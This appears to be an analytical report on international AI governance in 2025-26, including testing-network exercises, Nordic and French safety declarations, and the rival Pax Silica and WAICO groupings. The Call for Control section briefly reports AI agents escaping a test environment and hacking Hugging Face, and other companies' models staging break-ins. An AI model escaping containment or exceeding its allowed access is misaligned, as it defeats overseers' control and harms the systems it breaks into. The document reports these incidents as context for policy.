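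In December 2025 the ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Britain and the United States, two of its most important members, had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The network's new name also describes its work better, since members develop and compare ways of testing models but do not approve models for release.

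They have run three joint exercises, each mainly a trial of the testing methods:

- In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up when summarising a text, and its performance in several languages. They wanted to know whether different institutes running the same test would get the same result, and found that small differences in procedure could change the scores.
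- In the second, led by Singapore, members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. How well the safeguards held up depended on the language and the type of harm. The researchers also had a second AI model grade the answers, and its grades did not always match those of human reviewers.
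- The third, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. Agents take many steps and can fail at any of them, so the members concentrated on how to run such tests and did not try to rank the models.

The second exercise shows most clearly what a small state can gain from membership. A developer in California has little commercial reason to check whether its safeguards work in Kiswahili, and a test run only in English would miss a weakness that affects millions of Kenyans. Kenya would struggle to build a Kiswahili test alone. The published reports on the second and third exercises name nine participating members. The United States is not among them, so the smaller members have been doing much of the joint work without the country that hosts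 most frontier developers.

Membership in the network does not guarantee access to the most advanced models. Britain's institute is probably the best equipped member, but *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, a Reuters story carried by The Business Times in September 2026, cites reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. An institute that relies on a developer to grant access voluntarily can lose access to the newest models even if no government changes its policy.

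#### Why Kenya and Singapore, but not India or Brazil?

The network's founders were choosing partners for technical work, so population and economic output were poor predictors of membership. Singapore had named its own institute by May 2024 and later led two strands of joint testing. Kenya had far less testing capacity, but it had taken part in the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and it added an African member and one of the continent's most widely spoken languages to the network.

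India signed the Seoul ministers' statement but not the separate document on safety institutes. It announced its own institute only in January 2025, two months after the network launched. China and Brazil had not signed the document on institutes either. Germany and Italy can take part through the European Union. This history shows how the list came about, but not whether any government asked for a seat and failed to get one.

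States outside the network can get some of the same knowledge through bilateral deals. In November 2026 Norway, which is not a member, agreed with Britain that their institutes would share good practice on testing and knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced systems (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*).

The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026) carries the text of a renewed partnership in which Britain and Canada plan to coordinate their evaluations, exchange staff and pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Kenya, Singapore, Japan and South Korea belong to the testing network but not to that alliance, so they may learn how their partners test a model without learning the most worrying results.

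### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Neither country had been among the 28 at Bletchley. They were reacting to a summer of break-ins by AI models. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Anthropic and Meta then reported break-ins by their own models. In September, several company leaders called for slower development.

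The text, published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland, makes three requests, each to a different audience.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluation, by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and evaluations they trust.
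3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The first request was for mandatory testing. A company can promise to test its own models, but only a government can make testing mandatory, and the signers did not promise to legislate. Someone reading headlines about 20 countries demanding mandatory tests might reasonably assume that those countries were about to require them.

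The third request is more ambitious and vaguer. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency's inspectors can weigh uranium and check it against a country's records. An AI agency would have to measure what a model can do, and the science for that is much younger, as the testing network's exercises showed. It would also need to know which capabilities should trigger a meeting. Ministers promised in Seoul to work on such thresholds 28 months before the Nordic-led call, but the call does not name one.

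#### Who signed

The leaders or foreign ministers of 18 countries besides Finland and Norway backed the text at its launch, as did Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. Nine of the 18 countries were European: Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The others were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American country signed, and Singapore was the only signatory from East or South-East Asia.

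Ten of the 20 countries in the Nordic initiative had not signed at Bletchley, so it brought new governments into frontier safety, but it left out 18 of the 28 Bletchley signatories. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes all 20 as arguably middle powers, though that is generous for Iceland, which has about 400,000 people, and for Moldova.

Published totals soon differed. The Dutch government released its own copy of the text on 22 September, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries plus the Commission. In October, Chatham House still reported 20 countries and the European Union. The safest list to use is the one Finland published at the launch, along with an invitation to other leaders to add their names.

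Some of the recruiting was informal. Støre told reporters that he had texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and within ten minutes had the answer "Of course. We're in." *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes a group of Western leaders who were already discussing the subject among themselves, and reports that Carney had proposed an international "technology stability" body of his own. No ministry could have studied the benefits and drawbacks in detail in ten minutes. The decision was easy for Canada because the text matched what it already wanted and agreeing required no sacrifice.

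#### The reasons signatories gave

The two initiators wanted to slow the race between companies enough for governments to keep up. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb describes three ways of dealing with AI (competing, cooperating or withdrawing) and chooses cooperation. Støre adds that AI can strengthen the economy and public services, but that the most advanced models should develop only at a pace that keeps them under control.

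Singapore's explanation is the most useful for other small states. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong wrote that Singapore wanted to use AI for its people's benefit but had to guard against risks as the technology grew more powerful. He argued that effective safeguards need international cooperation because those risks cross borders. He also wanted practical ways to find common ground and bring in more countries.

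Wong's reasoning resembles the public-goods argument from the economics of climate treaties. Singapore cannot stop a model developed in California or Hangzhou from attacking its banks, however carefully it regulates AI at home. Wong did not claim that joining a small group would solve this. Six days after the launch, his foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that the world must consider "the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", and possibly an institution to set technical standards (The Irish Times, *Are global controls needed for AI?*, 2026).

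A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements. Balakrishnan's model was the UN's approach to climate change. Nearly all states belong to the 1992 climate convention, but they took another 23 years to reach the Paris Agreement. Singapore appears to be using the small group as a first step towards rules for everyone, which makes sense for a state that would have little say in a deal among large powers.

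António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the initiative the day it launched. He had already named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, and warned against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). His support answers the complaint that the group was setting itself up outside the UN, but he cannot commit any member state to the proposed institution.

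#### What the absent governments have said

*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing at the launch. South Korea was missing too. Only the American government had taken a public position that plainly conflicts with the text. President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" on AI, and Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. A UN institution that verifies compliance is close to what they were rejecting.

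China's absence is harder to reconcile with its stated position. At the same Security Council meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a consensus-based framework for global governance to be set up soon, with an important role for the UN. This is closer to the third Nordic request than to anything the Americans have proposed. China may dislike the demand that outside evaluators have access to its models, or it may prefer to lead its own initiative, but Fu's speech gives no reason to favor either explanation.

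Britain's absence puzzled commentators most, because it had started the AI summits and runs a leading testing institute. On 22 September, the day after the launch, Prime Minister Andy Burnham used his first speech to the General Assembly to announce a partnership with the United States on AI for defence. He also promised that Britain would lead work towards a global agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. Either plan could have given him a reason not to sign, since signing might have irritated Washington or limited his freedom to draft his own text, but Burnham did not publicly give either reason. Britain probably did not oppose the aims of the call, because it later made deals with Canada and Norway, and the British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their countries' initiatives could support each other.

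Japan already had its own process to promote, the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a voluntary code for developers that the G7 group of rich democracies adopted in 2023 under Japanese leadership. Five months before the call, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published a summary of a meeting between Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and President Macron. The summary expresses support for international governance in line with the Hiroshima process. Takaichi also wanted Japan to host an AI summit. This position predates the Nordic text, so it shows Japan's preference but doesn't explain why Japan stayed off the list.

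India and South Korea had each hosted an AI summit and endorsed its declaration, and press coverage of the launch includes no explanation from either for not signing. A government that has signed similar texts before could be missing because it disagreed, because its ministry was slow, or because nobody contacted it.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

France produced its own text seven weeks later. At the G7 summit he hosted in June 2026, Macron had appealed for a partnership among the main democracies and said he worried that AI companies could cut off other countries' access to their technology as easily as turning off a light. According to SecurityWeek, he also promised more money for France's AI industry in case international cooperation broke down. In the terms used in research on hedging, he was seeking a protector while also taking out insurance.

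On 9 November about 50 people joined a follow-up meeting at the Élysée, the French president's office, some in person and many by video. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part without signing the declaration. The governments of France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, according to both Stanciuc and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Bahrain's signature shows that France did not keep to the idea of a partnership among democracies.

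Ten AI companies signed as well: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not.

The participants set themselves three priorities.

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public collection. If they do, a health ministry in a country with no testing institute could look up how a model performed before buying it.

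Signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control. They also promised to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan to open secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers to report large-scale risks.

**Responsibility.** Developers promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, let qualified outside experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut the models off. Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable if AI causes large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

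Canada said it signed because the declaration would establish "the necessary foundations for safe adoption" of AI. That is a commercial argument as much as a safety one, because a hospital or bank is more likely to buy AI if somebody independent has tested it. The argument may appeal to governments that care more about growth than about distant dangers.

Britain and Japan described the meeting as useful but did not explain why they had not signed. According to Libnanews (2026), Burnham offered the British institute's expertise and talked about the G20, while Takaichi called for closer technical exchanges but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Her remark suggests unease with a single framework, though she did not present it as an objection to the text. Fifteen of the 20 countries behind the Nordic-led call, including Germany and Singapore, did not sign in Paris either.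 ABC Color does not list the leaders of Germany or Singapore among those taking part.

The main criticism is still the lack of enforcement, which the French group CeSIA pointed out. Stanciuc adds that there are no shared risk limits. The promise of a shutdown mechanism illustrates both problems. A company could build a working off switch and never use it without breaking its promise, because the signatories did not agree how dangerous a model must become before its developer has to turn it off. If a developer and an outside tester disagreed about that, nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute.

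Publication could be a modest form of enforcement for embarrassing failures, because customers, journalists and regulators will notice if nine companies put their test results in the public collection and a tenth does not. It works less well for the worst risks, such as biological weapons, because everybody would agree to call those results sensitive and keep them out of the collection.

### Who has joined what

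Beside one another, the lists show how little a state's earlier choices determined the later ones.

| State | Bletchley, 2023 | Testing network | Paris statement, 2025 | Nordic-led call, Sept 2026 | Paris Call, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No | Took part, did not sign |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No | No | Took part, did not sign |
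| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Took part, did not sign |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| India | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany | Yes | Through the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finland | No | Through the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
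| Norway | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Canada is the only country with its own seat in the testing network that signed all four texts. Of the network's nine member countries, only Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore signed the Nordic-led call at its launch. The governments best able to test models were therefore not especially likely to sign a demand for testing. Part of the reason the other five did not sign may be that a government with a working institute already gets what the call asks for, but none of them has said so.

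### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Burnham returned to his G20 promise at the end of November 2026. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of it. Britain will try to turn this into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in his home region in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out four guardrails:

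- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers report incidents quickly and are open about what they know, so that governments and the public hear about the risks.
- Independent experts can check how developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

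The second and third guardrails repeat most of what Finland, Norway and France had already asked for. A G20 negotiation would add the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and France, none of which joined the Nordic-led call in September, but it would leave out most of the call's supporters. Of those supporters, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye are G20 members, so Finland, Norway and Singapore would need an invitation to negotiate on a subject they helped put on the agenda.

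The larger difficulty is that G20 leaders normally issue statements that every member accepts, which gives the United States a veto over a text of the kind Trump attacked at the UN. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, quotes an unnamed senior figure familiar with the British government's discussions who expects to need something close to a "coalition of the willing". Another called a successful deal a potential victory for middle powers. Few people seem to know what form the compact will take. Politico expected Britain to begin private talks rather than make any substantial move when it takes over the presidency from Trump in Miami in December 2026.

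A compact that only willing members joined would be another small-group arrangement, with the same central gap as the Nordic and French ones. Britain's best inducement to join is probably its testing institute. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and the institute was due to publish proposals for international standards before the Miami meeting. Such expertise is a club benefit that a government without an institute would struggle to buy elsewhere, although Britain has not said that countries must sign the compact to receive it.

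### Which commitments bind anyone?

None of these texts creates a legal duty. States that signed at Bletchley, joined the testing network or endorsed the Nordic-led call can ignore or withdraw their promises without breaking international law, as can the governments and companies that signed in Paris in November 2026. The Manchester Compact has no text yet. Balakrishnan's framework convention and the institution that Støre likened to the nuclear agency could create legal duties, but only for states that ratify a treaty, and negotiations on one have not begun.

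Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has legally required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU market to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Eight of the 20 countries behind the Nordic-led call are EU members. Their leaders asked companies for testing that EU law already largely required, so they gave up very little by signing. Kenya and Singapore have no comparable law and would have more to do if they took the text seriously.

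Political promises can lead to binding rules when governments write them into national law, as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group did with their guidelines. It is too early to expect much of this for the AI texts of 2026. One of the first moves came from Britain, which had not signed. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the government would consider legislation to make companies report serious AI incidents, which is part of what Finland and Norway had asked for the month before.

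## Can a state belong to both the American and the Chinese AI groupings?

A state can belong to both. Kazakhstan has belonged to both Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain grouping, and WAICO, the Chinese-led cooperation body, since July 2026. In August, Reuters reported that American officials had drafted a letter telling their partners to choose between them, but by early December Kazakhstan had not announced that it was leaving either.

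Neither grouping is a frontier AI safety agreement, but both matter to safety arrangements because they offer chips, investment and training that a government could lose by offending their sponsors. They are also a direct test of the research on hedging, since the United States leads one and China leads the other.

### What Pax Silica offers and asks

Seven countries signed the founding *Pax Silica Declaration* in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August 2026. The declaration calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable" to the members' economic security. It is not binding, but it sets shared expectations about screening investment and protecting sensitive technology, according to The Times of Central Asia's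 *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* that members of the American grouping get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects and come under pressure to coordinate their export controls. American officials have also promised faster shipping. Under a scheme called PaxPass, partners that send valuable AI goods through Panama would get pre-approved processing, according to The National.

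Membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee access to the best American models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two latest models. The department made no exception for Pax Silica members, though it later lifted the order.

The 35 governments that signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity at that summit form a wider and looser group. They agreed to support innovation-friendly regulation, cooperate on research, energy, minerals and computing, and attract private investment. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that all of Pax Silica's members signed. That would include Finland and Norway, which called for mandatory testing of frontier models three months later. The two positions are compatible on paper because "innovation-friendly" is vague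 enough to cover almost any rule.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but lists complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

#### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, at a "Founders Retreat". They were the seven founders and the first three countries to join after the launch, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. No further signatures had become public by early December, although the American organiser, Jacob Helberg, had expected some from Europe.

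The full text in Tulsa Today does not name China or forbid signers to join other groups. The signers want to protect sensitive technologies, defined as those that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signers. They also want to protect critical infrastructure, defined broadly enough to include ports, energy systems and the digital platforms that manage them. They want to coordinate against economic coercion and help each other enforce their own protective rules.

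A rule that the Commerce Department released the same day may limit hedging more than the declaration does. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the rule aims to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. A country that hosts such data centres would have to turn away some Chinese customers whether or not it belonged to Pax Silica.

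### What WAICO offers and asks

WAICO rests on a treaty, so it is formally the stronger of the two, but its known obligations are vague. Its objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Kazakhstan's published legal summary covers cooperation on civilian AI, narrowing technological gaps between countries, and common approaches to governance, standards and safety. The Times of Central Asia notes that the summary mentions no commitments on data sharing, computing access, procurement or controlled technology.

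None of these descriptions of WAICO mentions testing a model before its release, setting a risk threshold or reporting incidents. Its safety aims are real, but it has no known procedure for achieving them. If WAICO took China's wider doctrine seriously, it would also find it hard to tell a member to restrain one of its developers. In a position paper released a week after WAICO's founding, China said that countries have the right "to independently choose their paths" of technology development.

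WAICO could still influence which AI systems governments buy and how they use them. Milev (2026) argues in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* that WAICO can shape the use of AI worldwide without formal authority. For example, if WAICO trains the officials who write a country's purchasing rules, those rules could come to require suppliers to meet Chinese standards.

### Who belongs to each

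WAICO's membership is harder to determine. A Reuters report on the founding, carried by The Straits Times, names six founders and counts another 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), which brings the total to 36. The South China Morning Post counted 38 by mid-August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

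| Grouping | Joined | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | December 2025 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United States |
| Pax Silica | January to May 2026 | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates |
| Pax Silica | From June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Italy, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal, European Union |
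| WAICO | 16 July 2026, 19 of the 29 founders | Belarus, Brazil, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela |
| WAICO | 30 and 31 July 2026 | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |

The Pax Silica names come to 27, two more than ITIF's count. The Straits Times still gave 24 in September. Totals vary with the date and with whether they include the European Union.

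Qatar may also belong to both groups. The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) names it among WAICO's founders, but other reports that rely on Reuters call Kazakhstan the only country known to be in both. If Qatar did sign in Shanghai, the United States still let it sign the San Francisco Declaration four months later.

### Kazakhstan's two signatures

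Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister and minister for AI, signed both documents for his country, in Washington on 25 June and in Shanghai on 16 July. Because the same minister signed both, the two memberships are unlikely to be a compromise between government departments that disagree.

Kazakhstan wanted mainly money and industry from Pax Silica. It hopes to make components for batteries, semiconductors and data centres as well as supplying raw materials, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Madiyev also spoke of technology transfer and access to partners' markets.

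Kazakhstan had much to offer in return. It produced about 40 per cent of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. Its planned projects include an American-backed tungsten mine and refinery, and a plant that would make 15 tonnes of gallium a year and has a long-term supply agreement with the Japanese company Mitsubishi. These would give Pax Silica members sources of both metals outside China, though neither project supplies anything yet.

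Kazakhstan wanted to influence AI rules through WAICO. Madiyev said that countries now compete for "the opportunity to help shape international AI rules" as well as for technology, talent and computing power. Kazakhstan offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana and a regional office for Central Asia. It also hoped for investment from other members and proposed a "Digital Bridge" with China for research, technology transfer and digital trade.

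Kazakhstan's two memberships therefore serve only partly different purposes. American partners would develop minerals and factories, while China would offer a seat in officials' discussions of standards, but Kazakhstan wants investment and technology from both. Because of this overlap, Kazakhstan seems to be insuring itself as well as choosing the best partner for each job. If one power cut back its cooperation, Kazakhstan would already have an agreement with the other.

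Kazakhstan would find it hard to leave WAICO. China is a neighbour and one of its main trading partners, and Kazakhstan signed the founding agreement during President Tokayev's official visit. Zamir Karazhanov, a political scientist quoted in The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026), thinks his country's views on access to technology are probably closer to China's. He expects American pressure to fail, but notes that Kazakhstan depends on foreign partners for much of its advanced hardware.

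### The American draft letter

Helberg had sounded relaxed about partners' ties with China in January 2026. He was asked about countries close to China at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, and said he did not want a "purity test". He added: "If you held everyone to that standard, you would quickly run out of friends." He treated minerals as less sensitive than chip manufacturing.

The draft letter, which Reuters reported on 14 August, was much stricter. It was addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement and said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It described a signature on the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". According to Outlook India, the letter said members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters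 that it was difficult for a country to present itself as a trusted partner while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision for AI.

That official's argument has some merit, because Pax Silica members discuss weaknesses in their supply chains and may share sensitive technology, which gives them reason to ask who else a partner is working with. But the draft did not say what would count as a conflict. It also did not mention China, set a deadline or provide a way to judge violations, according to a Tech Times analysis summarised in bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026). A government reading the draft could not tell whether attending a WAICO training course would disqualify it from Pax Silica.

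#### Did the American government send it?

There is no public evidence that the letter was sent. The draft was undated, and the State Department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". In early September, *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), from Azattyq Asia, the Russian-language Central Asian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, still described the letter as unsent. No recipient is known to have acknowledged receiving it since.

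American officials may have delivered the message in person. Azattyq Asia cites a report by the news site Cronos.Asia that Paul Kapur, the American assistant secretary of state for the region, visited Astana in late August and expressed concern about Kazakhstan's part in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. That report is the only evidence for the conversation, and it does not say how Kazakhstan responded.

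#### Did Kazakhstan change course?

A state cannot belong to both groupings in public. Shortly before a regional summit in Bishkek around the start of September, Tokayev told the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Kazakhstan's approach to fair access to technology was in line with China's. He called WAICO a significant step towards an open and effective international system. Three weeks later he signed the Nordic-led call for control of frontier AI, which neither the United States nor China had sponsored.

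Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but that is weak evidence that it was punished or changed its mind. The first ten signers were the earliest members, and Finland, Norway, Sweden, Germany and the Philippines were not among them either.

Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows Central Asia, told Azattyq Asia that joining both groups was not a mistake but that Kazakhstan probably had not expected the American government to object. He thought the pressure could easily backfire. The Americans would also hurt themselves by expelling a country they had recruited for its minerals.

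If they did want to penalise Kazakhstan, they could restrict its supply of advanced chips, which data centres have to replace every few years. Kazakhstan plans a "Data Center Valley" that could use up to a gigawatt of power. It could probably keep selling uranium to American utilities but lose the chips for this project, which is the part of its plan meant to take it beyond raw materials.

#### China's reply

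China has invited Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, to join WAICO, so it evidently does not regard membership of the American group as a bar. Its embassy in Washington told the Americans to stop sowing discord by urging countries to pick a side, and told Reuters that such actions would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests".

China can allow this openness because WAICO's members gain from belonging whether or not they also work with the United States, and each new member makes the organisation look more global. If the United States sends its letter and China asks for nothing similar, only the United States will have to raise its rewards to keep members, as in the worked example of rival groups.

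### How the ASEAN states chose

Five of the 11 members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional organisation, were founders of WAICO: Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar. Brunei and Vietnam joined two weeks later. Singapore and the Philippines belong to Pax Silica, while Thailand and Timor-Leste had joined neither by September. The Business Times article *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* says these choices seem to reflect different development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partnerships rather than a clear division into camps.

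Singapore has come closest to joining both. On 9 September its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament that the government was considering China's invitation to join WAICO (The Straits Times, *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*, 2026). Teo said the decision would depend on WAICO's objectives, areas of common interest and its fit with Singapore's existing commitments. She thought it more useful to look at the whole relationship with each partner than to compare initiatives one to one.

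Singapore then worked with China without joining WAICO. Six days after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong ended a visit to Beijing with several new agreements. The Business Times' *Singapore unveils green shipping, AI governance initiatives with China* (2026) describes one that compares Singapore's AI Verify testing framework with a Chinese industry standard for managing AI risks. A company that uses both could avoid duplicating some checks. The article reports no decision on WAICO.

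The timing alone doesn't show that one signature led to the other, though the visit looks like a move to offset the declaration, as Kuik's account of hedging would predict. Wong was already in China for the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and officials must have begun comparing the two frameworks well before November.

The Philippines, an American treaty ally, joined Pax Silica in April 2026, with plans for a 4,000-acre industrial hub for AI and advanced manufacturing on Luzon. In May the head of the Philippine agency in charge of the site said his government had refused American requests for the zone to operate under American law and for American personnel to have diplomatic immunity. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. Farmers' groups objected to losing land, and protesters marched against Pax Silica in Manila in August. A government that joins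 for investment may have to defend the terms at home, even if the declaration it signed has no legal force.

Malaysia joined WAICO but wants to buy from both sides. Its former trade minister said that the country's neutrality included access to chips from both America's Nvidia and China's Huawei. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) notes that Malaysia does 13 per cent of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging. Customers on both sides need that work, which gives Malaysia some protection if it offends one side.

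**Indonesia**, also a founder of WAICO, is providing the land and power for a data centre on the island of Batam, where an Australian company will run 170,000 Nvidia processors from early 2027. Indonesia and Malaysia both signed WAICO's founding agreement seven weeks before Wong and colleagues described them as having stayed out of the contest. That description doesn't fit the two countries' diplomacy, but it is fair about business, since their companies still depend heavily on American technology.

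ASEAN has no common position on either group. According to the South China Morning Post, Chinese officials lobbied ASEAN states before WAICO's launch and offered "exclusive privileges" to those that backed the Chinese framework. That report suggests that China, too, used members-only rewards, even though it did not ask states to stay out of Pax Silica.

### The Emirates, India and Brazil

The United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026. Middle East AI News describes the decision as an attempt to shape the group's rules before other members settled them. The country proposed a platform that would let partners verify where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Offering to be monitored makes sense for a state that wants to import large numbers of these chips. The Emirati AI company G42 had already given up its Huawei equipment to move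 closer to the United States.

Some commentators and opposition politicians complained when India was initially left out of Pax Silica. India joined in February 2026 and signed the San Francisco Declaration nine months later, but it is not among WAICO's known members, plausibly because of its border dispute with China. Unlike with the Proliferation Security Initiative, India accepted rules that an inner group had written, perhaps because it wanted investment in its growing chip industry.

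Brazil did the opposite, joining WAICO at its founding and staying out of Pax Silica, which its neighbour Argentina joined. Brazil and India both belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes China, so BRICS membership did not determine their choices.

Governments that joined WAICO have mostly given general reasons. Ethiopia's technology ministry spoke of its "growing commitment" to AI and digital transformation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Uzbekistan expected new technological partnerships and access to foreign expertise, according to Trend's *Uzbekistan becomes co-founder of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) similarly cites new opportunities for European business as a reason for joining the American grouping.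 None of the three presented its decision as a move against the United States or China.

### Fifteen states and four arrangements

| State | Pax Silica | WAICO | Call for Control, at launch | Testing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Invited, undecided in September | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | No | Yes |
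| Britain | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Norway | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Qatar | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| India | Yes | No | No | No |
| Philippines | Yes | No | No | No |
| Canada | Observer | No | Yes | Yes |
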